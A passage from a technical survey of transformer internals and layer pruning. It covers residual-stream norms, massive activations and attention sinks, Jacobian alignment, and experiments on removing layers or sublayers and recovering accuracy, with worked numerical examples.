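Whether training keeps the norms below a limit depends on the optimiser. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, explain why weight decay enforces a strict limit with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a bounded spectral norm. For a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies the norm by $1-\lambda\eta$ and adds at most $\eta$, so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ stays below it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is 10. The more common AdamW does not bound the spectral norm of its updates, so there the weights have to be measured. (Newhouse and colleagues rescale the spectral norm. A matrix from 1,024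 to 4,096 coordinates with norm 1 on their scale has an ordinary spectral norm of 2.)

### The length of the stream

Models with the same architecture can have streams of very different lengths. Muhtar and colleagues trained 16-layer models and measured the variance of the stream's coordinates after the last layer, averaged over tokens. It was about 3,000 in a model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 500 in a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens with smaller initial weights. The standard deviations are about 55 and 22, so $1/\sigma$ is about 2.4 times as large in the second model.

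Low variance has been associated with more effective layers, but it isn't enough on its own. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 brought the variance below 25, yet the share of layers that did substantial nonlinear work fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Weight decay shrinks the updates along with the residual stream, so the ratio between them need not improve.

The growth law also needs checking. In a further experiment with 16 and 32 layers, Muhtar and colleagues found that the variance of the updates rose only moderately with depth while the variance of the stream rose a lot, which is roughly what the theorems with a fixed update length assume. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across 38 trained language models, the stream's length grew exponentially in the vast majority of cases. If the length grows by a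 factor of $e^{0.1}$ per layer, the relative update is at least 0.105 at every depth. Plotting the logarithm of the length against depth shows which case applies, because exponential growth gives a straight line.

The explanation that Aubry and colleagues suggest for the growth doesn't work for pre-norm sublayers. They replace the update with $J_u h$ and assume that the Jacobians share their eigenvectors. But lengthening $h$ leaves the normalised input unchanged, so the derivative of a pre-norm sublayer along $h$, which is $J_u h$, is zero. The linearised model therefore predicts no growth.

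### One very long token

An average over tokens can misrepresent almost all of them. In many trained models, the first token's residual stream vector has a far larger norm than the others because a few of its coordinates are enormous. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, through its normalisation and weights, and then keep a stable direction.

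Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that massive activations emerge at the same layer in a given model, whatever the text. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP of the first layer writes them. When the researchers deleted that MLP's output for the first token only, the token's stream stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' streams, instead of becoming at least a hundred times as long. Some models, such as Pythia-410M, build up the activations in several stages.

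Later attention heads often give much of their weight to this token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Deleting the MLP output in Llama 3 8B removed the sinks as well. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a different normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks.

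The same paper finds that normalisation turns such a token into a nearly constant vector. For example, if a stream has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of typical size 1, RMSNorm divides it by 15.7, leaving 63.9 in the large coordinate and about 0.06 in each of the others. Two such tokens with unrelated small coordinates have a cosine similarity of 0.996 after normalisation. The sublayer is also much less sensitive to changes in such a token than in an ordinary one, so including these tokens makes claim 2 appear to hold better than it does for the rest of the text.

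#### What a ratio of 310 does to an average

Gahtan and colleagues measured how much longer the first token's stream is than the others'. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio reached its peak of 310 at layer 2. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, where the first has a stream of length 310 and the others have streams of length 1. The mean length is then 1.3, but the mean squared length is 97, and 99% of it comes from the first token. Computing $\sigma$ from the average variance therefore gives a value ten times too large for the other 999 tokens and a sensitivity bound ten times too small. A maximum over tokens describes only the first token. The bounds require the smallest $\sigma$ across tokens.

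The same token can make neighbouring layers look alike. Suppose a layer gives each of the 999 ordinary tokens an update half as long as that token's stream and leaves the first token unchanged. Dividing the length of the change by the length of the stream, with the whole text treated as a single matrix, gives 0.05 instead of 0.5. The first token also shrinks the relative error measured after a layer is removed, even if the removal has ruined the representation of every ordinary token.

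Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token streams, $x_0$ the first row, $M = \|x_0\|^2$ and $R$ the sum of the other squared lengths. Multiplying $X$ by the unit vector along $x_0$ gives a vector whose squared length is a lower bound for the square of the largest singular value:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

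where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. In the example, $M = 96{,}100$ and $R = 999$, so a single direction holds at least 99% of the matrix's squared size. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure how evenly the squared singular values are spread by their entropy. Their bound limits it to 0.19 bits here, compared with 10 bits for an even spread. In real models this entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers later, which they call a compression valley.

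The theorem holds regardless of the other tokens' streams. Even if those 999 streams were all perpendicular to each other, the entropy would be just as low, and deleting one row would make it high again. A compression valley is therefore not evidence that the middle layers have discarded information about ordinary tokens. Two measurements suggest that they haven't. Linear classifiers that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained on each layer's stream did best between 25% and 75% of the depth. Shirodkar and Narayanan found that in 13 of 14 models the smallest singular value of the stream matrix never fell below its value at the input, so no direction vanished.

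CKA reacts to long tokens in the opposite way. Gahtan and colleagues recomputed effective depth after scaling every token's stream to the same length. The gap in this table is the distance below the reference for equal perpendicular updates, and a larger gap means more similar layers:

| Model | Peak ratio of first token | Gap, original lengths | Gap, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 24% | 41% |
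| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.9 | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41% | 41% |

The gap hardly changed in the two models without a very long token. In the other three, the long token had made the layers look less similar than they otherwise were. Once all tokens had equal length, the sixteen models lay between 30% and 45%, so part of the apparent difference between model families came from one token.

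One possible reason is the length of the passages. Llama's first token is always the same start marker and attends only to itself, so its stream is identical in every passage. CKA subtracts any contribution that is the same in every average, but this stream has weight $1/T$ in an average over $T$ tokens, so its contribution depends on passage length. In layers with a massive activation, the averages would therefore mostly reflect how long each passage is.

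Excluding the first token from the data is also risky, because the layer that writes the massive activation may have little effect on other tokens, but later heads depend on that activation. Reporting separate figures for the first token and for the rest avoids both errors.

### Jacobians of trained layers

The Jacobian $J_u$ of a layer's update has one block for each pair of tokens, because attention lets earlier tokens affect later ones. Measuring only each token's effect on itself would give zero for a head that always copies the previous token. Automatic differentiation can multiply $J_u$ and its transpose by any vector, so the power method gives the spectral norm here too. Averaging $\|J_u v\|^2$ over random vectors $v$ with independent standard normal coordinates estimates the squared Frobenius norm, $\|J_u\|_F^2$.

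The same Frobenius norm can correspond to very different spectral norms. Muhtar and colleagues measured the decline of $\|J - I\|_F$ with depth in models of width 2,048. At that width, a Frobenius norm of 2 for one token could mean a sensitivity of 2 in a single direction or of 0.044 in all 2,048 directions. Only the second case supports claim 2, so anyone reporting a falling Frobenius norm should also report the spectral norm.

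They also replaced each layer with the linear map that best fits its inputs and outputs. In the 32-layer model, 14 layers counted as ineffective because replacing them this way raised the loss by less than 10%. The model's loss is about 2.6, so a 10% rise would multiply perplexity by 1.3, which is not negligible for one layer. They report that most layers were well above or well below this threshold. But this test also checks for linearity, and a linear layer such as $h \mapsto 2h$ can be far from the identity.

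A norm doesn't show whether successive layers respond to the same directions. Aubry and colleagues tested this by writing each Jacobian, without the skip connection, as $J_l = U_l S_l V_l^\top$. The columns of $V_l$ are the input directions to which the layer responds, and those of $U_l$ are the directions in which its output then changes. For two layers $l$ and $l'$ they computed

$$A = U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'},$$

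which is diagonal if the layers share these directions. In the trained models the strongest directions were aligned across depth, most of all between adjacent layers, while untrained models showed no alignment. It strengthened during training. Across the base models (those without fine-tuning), stronger alignment went with higher benchmark scores, with an $R^2$ of 0.75.

This affects how far a disturbance can grow. Suppose each of 32 layers responds to one direction with strength 0.05. If all layers read and write along that same direction, a disturbance grows by a factor of $1.05^{32} \approx 4.8$. If they all read direction $v$ and write to a perpendicular direction $w$, the responses add up to 1.6 along $w$, and a disturbance of length 1 along $v$ grows to $\sqrt{1 + 1.6^2} \approx 1.9$. The figure of 1.04, which assumes that each response is perpendicular to the existing difference, is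 too low in both cases. The layers are aligned with each other in both cases, so telling the two apart also requires checking whether $U_l$ and $V_l$ agree with each other.

### What a certified constant costs

One could avoid measuring sensitivities by training a model whose Lipschitz constant is small by design. Newhouse and colleagues tried this with transformers of 145 million parameters. They removed the normalisations, divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and kept every weight norm below a chosen limit throughout training. They also replaced the usual sum of stream and update with a weighted average,

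$$h' = \frac{N-1}{N}\,h + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(h),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the average, whereas $h + \mathrm{block}(h)$ could double a disturbance at every layer.

| Limit on weight norms | Certified Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
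| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text. With a constant of $10^{264}$, the output is guaranteed to change by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than $10^{-264}$, which is far below the smallest positive number in single precision, about $10^{-45}$. In practice the model is much better behaved than this guarantee implies. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

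A small Lipschitz constant would let us bound the effect of removing a layer on any text, without measuring it. If all streams and block outputs have size at most 1 and every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, skipping a layer changes the stream by $(\mathrm{block}(h) - h)/N$, which has size at most $2/N$. Later layers cannot enlarge this difference, so with 24 layers the final stream moves by at most 0.083. But at this scale, models with that kind of guarantee had roughly half the ordinary accuracy.

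Keeping the Lipschitz constant small may reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On Shakespeare's plays, a three-layer model with a constant below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. For language models of ordinary accuracy, claims about small changes must still rely on measured gains.

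### Inputs outside the measured sample

If none of 10,000 randomly chosen texts exceeds a given gain, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 texts from the same source would. This bound does not apply to texts from other sources. Gahtan and colleagues therefore describe effective depth as a measurement of a corpus, and all their values come from educational web pages.

Attention sinks are one reason that an assumption checked on some texts may not hold on others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the prompts with the strongest and the weakest sinks among 20,000 web texts. The sinks began at the same layer in both groups, but their strength in the middle and last layers differed. A head that attends to the first token on every measured text adds almost nothing on those texts and has a small derivative. On program code or another language, it may attend to something else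 and write a large update. An application that cuts off the beginning of a long conversation would also delete the first token, which those heads rely on.

The weight-based limits still hold after such a change, but they don't guarantee a small relative update. If $U$ is the limit on a layer's update, the relative update is at most $U/\|h\|$, and the weights of a pre-norm model don't guarantee that $\|h\|$ stays large. An unfamiliar text could produce updates that cancel one another and leave $\|h\|$ small. Recording $\sigma$ and the relative update while the model runs takes little compute, so one can at least detect when they leave the range in which the gains were measured.

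Removing a layer also takes the model outside the sample, even on the same texts, because every later layer then receives streams that the intact model never produced. One can measure how much each sublayer's output changes between the two actual streams, but this requires running the pruned model. One can then compare the two models' predictions directly, which tests claim 3 on those texts better than any bound.

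## Removing layers and measuring what is lost

Claim 3 is that a model without the layer makes nearly the same predictions as the intact model. One can test this by skipping the layer and comparing the predictions, without assuming anything about weights or Jacobians. But the result holds only for the layers removed, the task and the scoring method used, and the published experiments differ in all three.

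### The test, step by step

1. Choose what to remove. It can be one layer, several scattered layers, an unbroken run, or only attention or MLP sublayers. Results for single layers don't add up to a result for a group, because layers can back each other up.
2. Choose the calibration text. General web text suits a claim about the model as a whole. Examples from one task suit a claim about that task, and the resulting ranking may fail elsewhere.
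3. Rank the candidates. A similarity score such as Block Influence needs one pass of the intact model over the text. A ranking by measured loss needs a separate run for each candidate, but it includes the effect of the later layers.
4. Skip the chosen layers, so that the stream entering the first of them goes straight to the next remaining layer.
5. Evaluate on text that played no part in the ranking, and compare the score with that of the intact model and with guessing. Choosing between given answers is a much milder test than writing one.
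6. Decide whether to allow recovery training. Without it, the test shows whether the other layers, as they are, can manage without the missing ones. With it, the test shows whether a shallower model can relearn the behaviour from the remaining weights, which is a weaker claim about the removed layers.

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove eight layers from a 32-layer model, too many to test. Ranking the layers once by the loss measured when each is removed takes 32 runs. A greedy search, which removes the layer with the smallest loss, ranks the rest again and repeats, takes 228 runs and can still miss the best set. Suppose two of three layers, A, B and C, must be removed. Removing A alone loses 1 point and removing B or C alone loses 2, so the search removes A first. If removing A with either of the others loses 10 points, while removing B and C together loses 4, the search ends with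 a loss of 10.

Rankings of layers by measured drop in accuracy are also noisy. An accuracy of 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the layer with the smallest measured drop may rank first by chance.

### The experiments of 2024

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they removed the block with the smallest angular distance between its input and output. They then trained the shortened model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text with QLoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. Llama 2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so this added less than 0.02%.

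As the models lost more layers, their accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing. The drop came once the Llama 2 models had lost 45 to 55% of their layers, Mistral 7B 35%, Phi-2 25% and the Qwen models 20%. Recovery training moved the drop to only slightly larger fractions.

Without recovery training, the next-token loss jumped at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With recovery training, it rose slowly and steadily, even past that point, so some of the shortened models predicted web text fairly well while scoring near chance on MMLU. Before the collapse, the loss rose while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. One reason may be that MMLU accuracy depends only on which of four answers the model ranks first, so the correct answer can lose most of its lead without changing the score.

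Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that removes the deepest layers except the last. Without recovery training, it did badly even when they removed few layers. With recovery training, it did nearly as well as choosing layers by similarity, so a good score after recovery training is weak evidence that the removed layers were the right ones. They conclude that the training repairs the junction where the layers were cut out and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

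*ShortGPT* scores each layer separately by Block Influence on a collection of books and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Its main results involve no recovery training. The table gives scores before and after removal, and the average covers 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Parameters removed | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
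| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The models kept 85 to 92% of their average score. But the two smaller ones almost completely lost the ability to write a summary, which is what XSum tests. (The paper's introduction gives 52.2 for the MMLU score of the shortened Llama2-13B, where its results table has 54.7.)

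A percentage of the original score also makes the loss look smaller than it is, because a guessing model keeps part of its score. LLM-Pruner, one of the rival methods in the comparison, left Llama2-7B with 23.3% on MMLU. That is below the level of guessing, yet it counts as keeping 51%. Hinostroza and colleagues correct for this by measuring the lost share of the accuracy above guessing,

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\ 0)}{A - r},$$

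where $A$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $A_{-\ell}$ the accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations, so $r$ is 25%. By this measure Llama2-7B lost 39% of its HellaSwag performance, compared with 26% by the simple ratio.

The correction matters most for weak models. *ShortGPT* reports that Mamba-2.8B, which isn't a transformer, kept 90% of its average score after losing 25% of its layers. But the intact model scored within 1.3 points of guessing on five of the 13 benchmarks, so removing layers could hardly lower those scores.

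Another *ShortGPT* experiment removed nine of the 32 layers from a version of Llama2-7B with weights rounded to fewer digits. Perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4. Judged by MMLU, these layers are dispensable, as many late layers were when Sun and colleagues removed single layers and tested on the same benchmark, but the rise in perplexity indicates that the model was badly damaged.

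### Removing attention or MLP sublayers

Removing a whole layer can hide a large difference between its two sublayers. For the unrounded Llama2-7B, *ShortGPT* reports a perplexity of 7.60 with all layers intact and 13.37 without the last layer. Removing only that layer's attention gives 7.65, while removing only its MLP gives 12.35, so the MLP accounts for most of the increase.

The same difference appears when many sublayers are removed at once. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared removing whole layers, attention sublayers and MLP sublayers. Removing MLP sublayers was catastrophic for performance, but LLaMA-3-70B lost 1.8% of its performance and ran 43.4% faster with half of its attention sublayers removed.

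*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures for smaller models from the same study. Removing eight attention sublayers lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, whereas removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it to 53.4%. A LLaMA model that started at 68.2% fell to 68.1% without the attention sublayers and to 61.9% without the MLP sublayers.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to small attention updates. They say the updates are small because each token attends to few others, the tokens' representations have become alike, and the attention output vectors are short. They also find attention redundancy in randomly initialised models. Such models have no accuracy to lose, so redundancy in them can only mean that the updates are small. This result therefore supports claim 1 rather than claim 3.

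Attention sinks offer another way to choose which heads to remove, because the heads that form them add almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing heads with strong sinks left accuracy near its original level, while removing heads with weak sinks had more variable effects and sometimes lowered it. Strong sinks are concentrated in deeper layers. In the first layers, their meaning varies from model to model, so sink strength is a less reliable guide there.

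These averages hide at least one kind of task that needs attention in the top layers. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in those layers and kept the MLPs. The models were often surprisingly robust on questions about capitals, reading comprehension and news summaries, but on mathematics exercises their accuracy fell to chance in every case. The paper suggests that every token of an exercise matters for the answer, so the model may have to keep moving information between tokens up to the final layers.

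### Different rankings remove different layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, list the seven layers that two published methods remove from the same models. One method uses the cosine between a run's input and output, and the other uses the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Chosen by cosine | Chosen by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 23–29 | 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24, 27 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 23–29 | 9–12, 23, 25, 26 |
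| Baichuan2-7B | 23–29 | 4, 13–16, 26, 27 |

Of the seven layers that the cosine method and perplexity each select, only two or three are the same. This is partly because the cosine method replaces a block of consecutive layers. Still, more than half of the layers that perplexity selects lie in the first half of these 32-layer models or just past it. The claim that late layers are more dispensable than middle ones therefore depends partly on the score used.

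#### Changes of length

The cosine also does not measure changes in the stream's length. A layer that doubles the stream has a cosine score of zero, so it is the first candidate for removal. But removing it makes the next update turn the stream about twice as far. Multiplying the stream by 2 where the layer was would completely repair the damage.

Wang and colleagues make a repair of this kind for selected coordinates. They found that about 0.5% of the coordinates, or 20 of the 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, change far more between layers than the rest. Across layers 23 to 29 of that model, their variance was 37 times the average. For each of these coordinates they fit a scale and an offset,

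$$h_i \mapsto a_i h_i + b_i,$$

that best reproduce the value after the removed layers. They then drop any correction that makes predictions worse on held-out text.

Averaged over four models, the repair lowered perplexity by 41% when the removed layers were consecutive and by 3.6% when they were scattered. The scattered layers were chosen by methods such as the perplexity ranking, which already counts the harm done by a missing change of length, so less may have remained to repair. Scattered removal also leaves shorter gaps. A repaired model's perplexity doesn't measure the effect of removal alone, because twenty coordinates still receive a linear approximation of what the missing layers did to them.

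#### Whether the ranking depends on the task

*Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) seems to show that the same layers can be removed whatever the task. It feeds the output of a speech encoder into an ordinary language model and ranks runs of layers by angular distance. The distances were almost the same for text and speech, with an average difference of 0.007 in Qwen2.5-7B. At every level of removal, runs chosen for speech recognition gave speech translation scores within 0.06 points of those from runs chosen for translation.

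But the two rankings select nearly the same layers, so the resulting models must score nearly the same. The overlap shows that angular distance hardly depends on the task. It doesn't show whether a ranking by measured loss would have selected different layers for translation.

Hinostroza and colleagues made that comparison for text. In OLMo and Mistral, the cosine scores were similar across datasets, but the accuracy lost by removing a layer varied. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on the programming tasks. Ranking layers by accuracy also gave the best results when they pruned for general use, although in that setting the ranking was sensitive to the choice of calibration data.

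Moumen and colleagues also found that similarity can mislead about how many layers can be removed. When they adapted Qwen2.5-7B to speech with additional training, the share of layers they could remove within their limit on errors fell from 28.6% to 17.9%, even though the average angular distance of the removable runs also fell, from 0.35 to 0.32. A smaller distance is usually taken to mean that a model can tolerate more removal.

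### Choosing an answer and writing one

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the possible answers, only removing one of the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write its answer, removing a middle or late layer often caused substantial losses too. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring.

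Written answers can lose points for their form as well as their content. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral without layer 24 continued to ramble after giving a valid answer. Removing layers doesn't always do much harm to generation, though. When Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers, although it had less room to fall because it started at 43% instead of 69%.

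The kind of task matters as well as the scoring. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues measured the following changes in accuracy after removing one layer:

| Task | Largest loss in early layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a stored value by its key | about 80 points | near zero |
| HellaSwag | about 30 points | negligible, with some slight gains |
| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics | about 6 points | losses continue into the middle layers |

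Removing a single layer could do much more damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that require a written solution. Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points in the worst cases, which included removing layer 6, 23 or 35. Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from zero, and experiments with other tasks had already shown that the last layer is hard to remove without harming performance.

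#### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to see what goes wrong. Summaries remained mostly stable, but removing certain layers sharply lowered GSM8K and programming scores. These layers differed between models and tasks.

Repetitive text, a common side effect of removing layers, doesn't explain all of this. Near the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama, the models still wrote fluently but made calculation mistakes. One shortened model had to work out how many eggs a group of chickens lays in a week if each lays six a day. It correctly found that there were 32 chickens, but then got both multiplications wrong, writing $32 \times 6 = 364$ and $364 \times 7 = 2448$.

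Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing by asking 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy. Small errors could not have accumulated from token to token, as they can in a long answer, so the removal must have damaged the prediction directly.

Removing layer 23 caused a similar failure in programming. Qwen made many more errors in matching brackets, such as closing a square bracket with a round one. One such mistake makes a program fail, even if the rest of the code is sensible.

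### What recovery training restores

To recover performance after removing about a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues trained the shortened model on answers written by the intact one. Recovery differed most between multiple-choice and generation tasks. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks and 63% on generation. Training on the dataset's own answers to the same prompts instead gave 88% and 32%. Using the intact model's answers therefore nearly doubled recovery on generation but made little difference on multiple choice.

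(They also report a gain of 25.9 points on multiple-choice tests with a different dataset. The baseline in that comparison matches scores that they credit elsewhere to another group's training runs, so the gain may partly reflect a different training procedure.)

They then tried training all the weights on solutions to GSM8K problems, with seven layers removed from Qwen and eight from each of the other two models:

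| Model | Intact | After removal | Best after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |

Shrestha and colleagues describe this as a more favourable setting than their general training because the training data match the test, but its results aren't an upper limit on recovery. When a similarity score was used to remove the same number of layers, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after the general training, which changed far fewer parameters. Mistral, with seven layers removed instead of eight, reached 28.5% after general training followed by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The results show that recovery is difficult with modest resources, but the paper doesn't claim it is impossible.

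Arithmetic and programming errors persisted after training. After layer removal, the models' average accuracy on the one-token arithmetic test was 29%. Llama recovered best, reaching 50% after training, compared with 60% when intact. In programming, the trained models still left brackets unmatched and used undefined variables. Even when most of Qwen's programs were valid again, far fewer were correct.

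A much larger training run gives some idea of whether more data would help. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a published model that had half of its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further on the intact model's answers. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of the original's score. Its accuracy on one-token arithmetic fell from 58% in the original to 13%, compared with 10% for guessing a digit, and the training didn't restore it. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because Minitron lost twice the share of layers that their own models did, and its developers report better results after additional stages of training.

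Training a component outside the language model can also compensate for removed layers. In Moumen and colleagues' speech systems, a small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into inputs for the language model. They removed 28.6% of the layers from Qwen2.5-7B and trained only the MLP of the layer after the gap, which left an error rate of 5.93% on clean speech. Retraining the projector as well lowered the error rate to 2.36%, close to the original 2.01%. The final score therefore depends partly on the projector, not only on the remaining layers.

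Removing fewer layers avoids much of the problem. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, models with two layers removed kept about 85 to 90% of their performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers increased the speed to about 1.3 times the original, but reasoning declined disproportionately.

### Whether late layers are needed for reasoning

Gromov and colleagues suggested that late layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning, because scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B but ranked the layers by the accuracy lost on the task's own training examples. With 22% of the layers removed, accuracy on HellaSwag was still above 75%. They concluded that the decline in the first study came partly from a poor choice of layers and that reasoning doesn't need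 every layer.

This is convincing for HellaSwag and consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that removing single middle or late layers hardly affects that benchmark. But HellaSwag only involves choosing between four continuations, so it is a weak test of the multi-step calculation that GSM8K requires.

The Qwen model in the recovery experiment is a closer test. Shrestha and colleagues chose the seven layers to remove by greedy search, measuring the loss on GSM8K training problems. The ranking was therefore as well matched to the task as in the HellaSwag experiment, and more thorough because they remeasured the losses after each removal. Accuracy still fell from 89.4% to 2.1% before recovery training. A greedy search can miss a better set of layers, but this result gives no sign that better ranking alone would find a quarter of the layers that are dispensable for written mathematics.

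Choosing which layers to skip by measured performance doesn't always give better results after recovery training. After general training, Qwen kept 58% of its GSM8K score when the layers were chosen greedily and 33% when they were chosen by Block Influence. Block Influence did better in Llama (76% against 65% for the greedy choice) and Mistral (40% against 23%). The greedy search measures damage before any training, and the layers that do the least damage when first skipped aren't necessarily the easiest to compensate for later.

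The evidence supports the claim that written calculation depends on particular layers whose depth varies from model to model, but not that reasoning takes place mainly in late layers. For Llama, Shrestha and colleagues found the arithmetic failures at middle depth, and Song and colleagues found the largest GSM8K losses in early and middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, the critical layers were spread from layer 6 to layer 35. Showing that a given model's late layers can be removed therefore requires a test on written calculation, whatever the model's score on MMLU or HellaSwag.

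### Accuracy without reliable confidence

Two models can have the same accuracy but assign different probabilities to their answers. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the sublayers by cosine similarity on eight passages of web text and tested the models on eight classification and question-answering datasets.

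They measured confidence with the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into group $b$. If a model is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, the error is 0. If removal raises its confidence to 95% without changing any answer, accuracy stays at 70% but the error becomes 0.25. Anyone who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would then miss many mistakes.

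Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations of the models' answers. Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, score how much each word contributed to an answer by changing the input and observing the effect. An explanation counts as faithful if deleting its top-ranked words lowers the model's confidence a lot and keeping only those words leaves it high. Faithfulness and calibration often got worse after layers were removed, and could fluctuate considerably even where accuracy was stable.

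The two effects may be partly the same. For example, a model choosing between two answers might be 90% confident in one, and deleting the most important words might lower this to 30%, a difference of 0.6. If removing a sublayer halves the gap between the two logits on every input, the confidences become 75% and 40%, and the difference shrinks to about 0.35. The explanation now looks much less faithful, although the model gives the same answers and the same words still matter most. Some of the measured loss of faithfulness could therefore come from such a change of scale rather than from the explanation pointing to the wrong words.

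Accuracy can also mislead in these tests. In Llama-2, removing a single attention sublayer raised accuracy on film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%, probably because the intact model favoured one of the two answers and the removal happened to weaken that bias. On another set of reviews with two possible answers, the intact model scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give, so stable accuracy there shows only that the model still does no better than chance. In both cases, comparing the full output probabilities of the intact and reduced models on the same inputs would reveal changes that accuracy misses.

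## Deciding what a removable layer does

Suppose a model has to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and its residual stream holds one score for each. The right answer starts at 0 and the wrong one at 1. Two layers, A and B, then each add 6 to the right answer's score, which puts it ahead by 11. Without one of the layers, the right answer still leads by 5 and has a probability of 99.3%. Without both, it trails by 1 and its probability is 27%.

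Now change B so that it only tops up the score. If the right answer's score is $x$ when the stream reaches B, the layer adds $\max(0, 6-x)$. With A in place, B adds nothing. (Both examples ignore normalisation.)

| Layers removed | Lead if both layers write | Loss | Lead if B only tops up | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.00002 | 5 | 0.007 |
| A | 5 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.007 |
| B | 5 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.007 |
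| A and B | −1 | 1.31 | −1 | 1.31 |

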